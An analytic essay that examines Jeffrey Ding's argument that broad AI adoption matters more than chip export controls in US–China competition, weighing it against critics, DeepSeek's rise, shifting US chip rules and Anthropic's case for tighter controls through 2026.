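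But Beckley draws a different conclusion about chips. Although he warns against choking China economically, in the same article he recommends "targeted export and investment controls in critical sectors," such as advanced semiconductors. He also calls competition with a peaking power "a sprint, not a marathon," almost the reverse of Ding's description of competition over AI. Beckley's priority is to deter China over Taiwan in the next few years, so he wants measures that work quickly.

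Other scholars doubt the premise. The China scholar Evan Medeiros argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a country can peak economically without peaking geopolitically, and that American leaders probably wouldn't recognize a peak until years later. He thought basing policy on the idea would be unwise and even dangerous.

This argument also seems hard to reconcile with Ding's claim that controls matter little to long-run leadership. If a chip shortage could slow China's whole economy, it would hold back the broad productivity growth that Ding says makes countries powerful, and the controls would then matter a great deal to leadership.

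Ding's confidence that the United States will win anyway best reconciles the two claims. He told The New Bazaar that the country was "very well positioned to win the AI race in the long term." If so, slowing China down further adds danger without changing who leads. The argument is coherent, but it makes his case depend heavily on the diffusion deficit, which he measured with data mostly from 2021 or earlier. Someone less sure that America will stay ahead could reasonably accept some extra danger for a larger lead.

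The timing is also a problem, because Ding expects AI to take decades to raise productivity across an economy. If so, a shortage of AI chips in the 2020s could hardly cause a general slowdown that decade, when Beckley thinks China is most dangerous. According to Beckley, China's growth rate had already fallen by more than half during the 2010s, before the 2022 rule. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* seems more convincing on this point. There Ding treats a stalling China as a risk that follows from its own weaknesses, and asks Washington to focus more on that risk and less on the fear of being overtaken.

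### A small yard

Cardiff Garcia, the podcast's host, suggested that some economic conflict was inevitable with a country that sees the United States as an opponent. Ding agreed. He called the Biden administration's idea of a "small yard, high fence" "really useful." The phrase means strict controls on a few sensitive technologies and open trade in everything else. Ding hoped the two countries could confine their conflict to a few areas rather than let it affect the whole economy.

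This concession means Ding accepts some controls in principle, but he didn't say whether AI chips belong inside the yard. When Garcia pointed out that semiconductors matter to both security and much of the economy, Ding admitted the idea was "tough to implement."

The December rule shows one reason why. A ban on the best chips is less effective if China can buy memory and build its own processors, so the government restricted memory, along with the tools China could use to make memory itself. It also claimed authority over foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain even one chip made with American equipment. CSIS noted that this could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool in the world, although the rule exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls.

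The administration did try to leave some trade unrestricted. Chinese firms could still buy older memory chips for uses other than AI, and CSIS describes protecting American companies' sales of less advanced technology as one of the policy's three aims. Still, a technology with uses almost everywhere is unusually hard to restrict, and chips seem to fit that description almost as well as AI does.

### Ding's program at home

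Ding's main proposal is to train many more people to put AI to use. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for subsidizing chip factories, also included programs to expand training in science and engineering. Ding told The New Bazaar that the factories got far more money than these programs, and got it faster. He wants the government to carry out the training programs in full, and he repeated his 2023 call for more support for community colleges.

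Ding thinks such programs lose out because they help everyone a little. Chip companies have a strong reason to lobby for factory subsidies, but nobody lobbies hard for slightly better technical education across the country. This partly answers Drezner's complaint that Ding's theory ignores politics, but it also suggests Congress is unlikely to follow Ding's advice. Drezner had also argued in the roundtable that even far-sighted politicians have little incentive to act on a process that takes decades. Ding replied that the act's workforce programs were long-term investments of the right kind, "provided they are fully implemented."

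The government would also have to avoid training people too narrowly. Ding observed that two or three years earlier, he and Garcia might have been discussing facial recognition instead of language models. A training program focused on image recognition would not have prepared people for that change.

He also wants closer links between universities and industry. One model is a Canadian program in which employers and universities jointly fund student internships. The United States already has a strong position in university-industry research. Ding reported that from 2015 to 2019 it produced more than twice as many AI papers with both university and company authors as China did. For smaller businesses, Ding again recommended technology centers and field services, such as the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which sends experienced specialists to help firms adopt new technology.

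The last part of the program is skilled immigration. Ding told Garcia that Japan's restrictive policies had cut it off from foreign software engineers while the United States was attracting them.

Most of these proposals would make sense with or without chip controls. The federal bureau that runs the controls has only a few hundred employees responsible for exports, according to CSIS, so abolishing it would free little money for community colleges. Ding's argument for adoption instead of restriction is most persuasive where restriction uses up something that adoption needs, as when the government turns away Chinese engineering students. For chip controls, the competing drawbacks are lost sales, retaliation and the demands on officials' attention. Ding worries about attention in particular, and told The New Bazaar that a mistaken idea of competition could distract Washington from other risks,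 including accidents with powerful AI systems, which may require cooperation with China.

### AI that improves AI

The objection Ding hears most from people in national security is that AI, unlike any earlier technology, could rapidly improve itself. They fear, in part, that some country will suddenly have the equivalent of "a hundred million programmers," which it could use for cyberattacks to gain a decisive military advantage. A lead of a few months might then matter more than decades of adoption, and delaying China's labs would be very valuable.

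Ding's reply that businesses would still take a long time to adopt AI doesn't really answer this objection. A government could use a hundred million programmers to attack its rivals' computers without waiting for trucking companies to reorganize. Ding had already told the Senate that his argument applied less to military power, and that limit matters a great deal here.

In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen asked whether AI might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. If AI systems could adapt AI to each business, a country would need fewer of the engineers that Ding wants to train, and its supply of chips might matter more.

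In December 2024 Ding called rapid self-improvement a "conjecture." It looks less speculative now that AI systems do a growing share of the leading labs' research, although this isn't the sudden jump that his critics fear. The history of electricity and computers offers little guidance about a technology that is used to develop its own successors. Ding may still be right that ordinary businesses will adopt AI slowly, but that is a weak reason to dismiss controls meant to keep China from reaching the most powerful systems first.

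## Chinese AI advances and changing US chip policy, 2025 to 2026

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Gregory Allen writes in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that within a week, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia had briefly lost more than $600 billion in market value. A month before releasing R1, DeepSeek had reported training a model about as good as GPT-4 for $5.6 million. In 2023 Ding and his coauthors had judged China to be years behind in large language models, which was clearly no longer true.

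Commentators disagreed about what this meant for the chip controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's AI progress, because engineers short of chips were learning to use them more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) concluded that the United States needed smarter controls.

DeepSeek reported using Nvidia's H800, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023, so its success doesn't show how a lab would do under strict controls. Good engineers evidently got a lot out of limited hardware, but they could presumably have achieved more with additional chips.

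R1 is good evidence for Ding's claim that no country can monopolize innovation in AI, though that claim covers ideas and not chips.

### Washington's changing rules

The Biden administration issued its last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy*, the rule extended license requirements for advanced data-center chips to the whole world, set quotas for more than 140 countries, and limited exports of closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The "diffusion" in its name referred to the spread of American AI technology abroad, so the rule had little to do with Ding's proposals.

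The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May. David Sacks, the president's top AI adviser, complained that it had "restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world," according to the Center for a New American Security's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025).

Policy toward China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to Kahn (2025) in *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough*, Nvidia told investors it would take a $5.5 billion charge for lost sales. That summer the administration agreed to license H20 sales. In *Back to the Future*, Rhodium Group writes that the administration hoped the reversal would keep China dependent on American technology, but doubts that this hope fits Beijing's drive for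 self-reliance.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) media briefing said it was Nvidia's second-best chip and about six times better than the best one then available to China. Trump still withheld Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell.

No comment by Ding on the H200 decision is readily available, and his general arguments don't make clear what he would think of it. He accepts strict controls on a few technologies but hasn't said which chips should be among them.

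Ding has also criticized the Trump administration's broader AI policy. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he acknowledged that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 identifies slow adoption as the main bottleneck for AI. But he compared the plan to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death, and said the administration had done much more to damage than to help America's ability to spread AI over the coming decades. This criticism was about AI adoption in the United States, not chip sales to China.

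### An opportunity for Huawei

Ding spent much of 2025 restating his case for AI adoption, including on the Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy* and Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* He applied it to restrictions on CSIS's podcast *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, published on March 27, 2025. Americans were in a better position than the Chinese to put AI to wide use, he said, so Washington should care more about "running fast" than about keeping new technology out of Chinese hands.

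Ding made a more specific argument on April 30, about two weeks after the H20 restrictions, when he told Kevin Wang in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025) that controls on Nvidia help Huawei by removing its biggest competitor in China. Many Chinese companies would still prefer Nvidia's chips, both for training models and for running trained models (inference). Developers are also used to CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips. Ding noted that Huawei had repeatedly announced chips to rival Nvidia's, but people then found problems with their efficiency and energy costs.

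But Ding thought even disappointing chips might be enough if customers had nothing else to buy. Huawei would gain customers, reinvest the money in better technology, and eventually wear down Nvidia's advantage. This applies the warning he and Dafoe gave in 2020 about industries where early leaders build up experience and scale.

Ding's mechanism works only if Huawei is held back by a lack of money and customers. If the main obstacle is the machines that its suppliers can't buy, extra revenue will help much more slowly. Projections from a guest on ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* suggest that the machines are the main obstacle. He estimated that the best American chip was about four times as powerful as the best Chinese one and, based on the two companies' published plans, that Nvidia's chip of late 2027 would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's. He didn't expect China to match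 Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, until the end of 2027.

These are forecasts based on corporate plans, and they compare single chips. Huawei can partly compensate by linking more chips together, as Schneider pointed out. The ratios also depend heavily on what is compared. The fourfold gap between the two countries' best chips is smaller than the sixfold advantage that the CFR speaker gave to Nvidia's second-best. Still, none of this is evidence that protection from Nvidia had let Huawei catch up by then.

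Selling chips to China might not keep it dependent either. Rhodium Group argues that Biden's controls greatly strengthened Beijing's push for self-reliance, but doubts that allowing sales again will reverse it. If Rhodium is correct, Ding may be right about the harm the controls did, but it is mostly too late to avoid it.

### Does China still have a diffusion deficit?

Ding's confidence in running fast depends on China being slow to adopt AI. In spring 2025 the host of Sinica suggested that strong technology companies and a new enthusiasm for open-source AI might be changing that, and the two discussed how Ding might tweak the chapter on China in a second edition of his book. Open models remove one obstacle, since a firm can download a good model instead of building or renting one, but the firm still needs people who can make the model useful.

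On the CSIS podcast, Ding said that China favored an innovation-centered approach and neglected broad technical education. His description of China's approach as innovation-centered was already becoming dated. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) traces the AI+ Initiative, a plan to build AI into every sector, to the Chinese government's 2024 work report. Recommendations for the next five-year plan have since formalized the initiative and treat AI as a general-purpose technology, the same category Ding uses.

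Hao Chen of Harvard and Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School call this a "diffusion-forward" strategy. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen argues that American talk of an AI race has obscured the fact that the two countries are competing over adoption more than over the best model. This argument accepts much of Ding's theory but makes his forecast less certain, because if adoption decides the outcome and China is now organizing its policy around it, Americans have less reason to assume that they will win.

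An adoption strategy doesn't guarantee that firms will adopt anything useful. In early 2025, many reports described Chinese hospitals, local governments and military units using DeepSeek. Ding complained in ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, in February 2026, that few people had asked how these organizations were deploying it. Many of them had bought an "all-in-one machine," a server that came with a DeepSeek model installed.

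Ding listed several problems with the machines, drawing on reports by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. Some ran only smaller, distilled versions of the model. Owners had trouble updating the software without buying new hardware. Vendors wanted quick sales, and many buyers wanted good publicity. Companies that tried to use the machines seriously often gave up because they lacked the skills to maintain them. Leiphone's writer concluded that the boom had ended within four months.

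The story fits Ding's theory closely, because buyers had the invention but lacked ordinary engineers. It also illustrates his older point that Beijing finds it easier to order spending than to raise skills. But it concerns only one product, and the buyers may have switched to cloud models. American companies could well have wasted money in similar ways, so the episode can't show which country is ahead.

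Recent figures that measure business adoption of AI the same way in China and the United States are hard to find. In May 2026 Ding wrote that the share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing was half the American share. In his 2023 testimony, he had reported that the American rate was more than double China's in 2018. If the newer figure is recent, the gap has hardly narrowed in years, which would strongly support his argument. But he gave no date for it, so it may not be new evidence, and cloud use is not a measure of AI use.

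The popularity of Chinese models is not evidence on this question, because an American developer who uses one adds to American adoption. In March 2026 Ding linked to a page, which he labeled "sloppy," reporting that Chinese models accounted for 61% of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. That figure would include use by American developers. Ding later gave the example of Perplexity, an American AI company that lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. By his theory, this is good for the United States because it is profiting from a foreign invention.

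China probably still has some diffusion deficit, since a shortage of technical skills takes a long time to fix. But the current evidence for that deficit gives only weak support to Ding's argument that the United States should focus on its own progress rather than on restricting China.

### The case that computing power is decisive

The opposing view is that the country with the most advanced chips will have the best AI, and that having the best AI will matter a great deal. The AI company Anthropic argues this in *2028*, published on May 14, 2026. The paper describes two possible worlds in 2028, one in which the United States has a commanding lead and one in which China is level with it and authoritarian governments shape how the world uses AI. Anthropic thinks there is limited time to determine which one happens, and wants the United States to do more to keep Chinese labs from getting restricted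 chips.

There is good evidence that Chinese labs are short of computing power. Chan, a China analyst who submitted testimony for a House committee hearing in April 2026, reported that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of more than $160 billion for each American company.

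Chan attributes the shortage partly to export controls and partly to a lack of capital, so some of the gap would remain if the controls ended. He also says the United States would have a decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute" and the race to human-level AI. Ding and Anthropic disagree largely about whether that condition holds.

David Feith, a former Trump administration official, argued for tighter controls in a June 2026 piece published by the Hudson Institute. He complained that policy on advanced chips had become less clear, even though the AI Action Plan called for denying advanced computing power to adversaries. He supported the original block on the H20 and pointed out that the chip's memory makes it useful for deploying AI on a large scale.

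This detail is a serious problem for Ding's view, because adoption happens through deployment. A lab trains a model once, but the model uses computing power every time a hospital or factory asks it a question. A chip shortage could therefore slow adoption itself.

Chinese chipmakers may relieve some of the shortage. The Leiphone review that Ding translated describes four Chinese chip startups competing with Nvidia's 4090, a less advanced chip used to run models, rather than with Nvidia's best chips for training them. But in March 2026 Ding's newsletter linked to a Chinese financial article reporting that two such companies, Moore Threads and MetaX, lacked large orders. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that summer's AI conference in Shanghai, that China was treating scarce computing power as a condition to manage rather than a crisis.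 That suggests China's AI industry can continue despite the shortage, though it would presumably progress faster with more chips.

Some people who take the controls seriously do not expect them to secure a permanent lead. Allen wrote in March 2025 that they could at best slow and disrupt China's progress. If the aim is only to delay China, the value of the controls depends on how useful the delay is.

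### When AI starts to matter

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, his May 26 reply to Anthropic in ChinAI, Ding argued that the case for controls depends on when AI begins to change national power. If that happens within two years, slowing China down now is valuable, and any harm from the controls will come too late to matter much. If it takes ten years or more, the controls will slow China down before AI matters much to national power, and by the time it does, China will have built its own advanced chips and supply chains that the United States can't disrupt.

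This is a much better argument against controls than the claim that no country can monopolize AI, because it applies to chips. But it assumes that China can build a competitive chip industry within the decade. Ding calls this a risk but doesn't estimate its size. If the chip gap stays wide for ten years, controls could keep slowing Chinese adoption throughout that time.

He was scathing about the two-year timeline. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and asked why the crucial year was now 2028. In his experience, human-level AI is "always two years away." AI has improved so quickly since then that the joke is already unconvincing. But progress in the models doesn't refute the rest of his argument, which is about how long institutions take to use a new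 capability.

His evidence included an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up bad output, and its main job became designing the environment the AI agents worked in. Ding inferred that reorganizing a whole economy or military this way would take far longer. That seems reasonable, though the experiment also shows that a lab might need only a few people to benefit.

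Ding also extended his diffusion theory to military power, though he had told Congress in 2023 that it had less bearing there. He cited research showing that electricity transformed militaries over decades, mainly through communications, transportation and logistics. Anthropic, citing the war in Ukraine, had claimed that a government could field new AI capabilities in weeks. Ding replied that people had overhyped AI's role in drones there. He added that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology and staff between its military and civilian industry.

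Ding's historical case makes it less likely that one new model would transform an entire army, but some uses of a model don't require such a transformation. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese lab had built Mythos, a model that can find and exploit security flaws, the Communist Party would have had first access to a tool for penetrating critical American infrastructure. Ding saw "some validity" in this because Chinese regulations might require a lab to report such flaws to the government, though he found the rules ambiguous. He doubted that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and noted that when the software maker Mozilla worked with Mythos, many of Mozilla's systems proved relatively secure.

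This argument addresses the fear of AI-driven cyberattacks more directly than his 2024 comments did, but his own theory of diffusion weakens it. Mozilla has skilled engineers, but a small hospital or water utility may take years to adopt better defenses, for the reasons Ding says adoption is slow. An attacker needs only one competent team. If he is right about diffusion, the early years of a powerful hacking tool could be especially dangerous, which would be a reason to delay a rival's access to it.

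Ding also objected that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on AI safety, which Anthropic says it wants. He thought the harm would be greater if governments relied on features built into chips to verify how other countries use them. He had told Wang a year earlier that the United States and the Soviet Union shared some nuclear safety information during the Cold War, and that such exchanges depend on trust between scientists, which takes time to build. Even so, he allowed that "the juice might be worth the squeeze on that front," but asked supporters of tighter controls to acknowledge this harm.
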